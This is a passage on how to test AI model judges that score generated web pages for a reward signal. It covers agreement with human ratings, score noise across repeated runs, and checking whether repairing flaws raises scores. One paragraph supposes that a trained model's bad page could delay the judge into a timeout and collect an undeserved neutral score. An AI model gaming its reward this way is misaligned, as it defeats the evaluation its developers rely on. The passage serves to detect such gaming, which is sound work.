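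A judge can agree well with people and still fail other tests. Rusia and colleagues found that model judges agreed best with people about which designs were alike. But when they altered designs by increasing amounts, the score from the best of these judges, Grok 4.6, didn't move steadily in one direction. They instead used an embedding-based method because it passed all of these tests.

A judge's scores also vary when nothing has changed. CogEvol scored the same 500 pages three times. The three runs gave the same interaction measurement for 93% of pages, the same layout score for 81%, and the same scientific correctness score for only 56%. A page's highest and lowest correctness scores differed by an average of 0.55 points on a scale from 0 to 5. A half-point drop on one broken page may therefore be noise, so the test needs many pages, each scored several times.

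The test set should include pages that the judge can't score. If every judge call for one part of CogEvol's reward fails or times out, that part gets a neutral default score, and the system flags the page for filtering. This happened for about 0.3% of pages under the training workload. If the flagged pages stayed in training, a bad page that delayed the judge could score better than it deserved. The team doesn't report this happening, but a rise in timeouts during training would be a reason to check for it.

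Some of the broken pages should come from the trained model, because its pages are the most likely to contain flaws the judge misses. A developer can also run the test in reverse by repairing a dead button on one of that model's high-scoring pages and scoring the page again. If repairs like this don't raise the score, training doesn't reward the model for making them.
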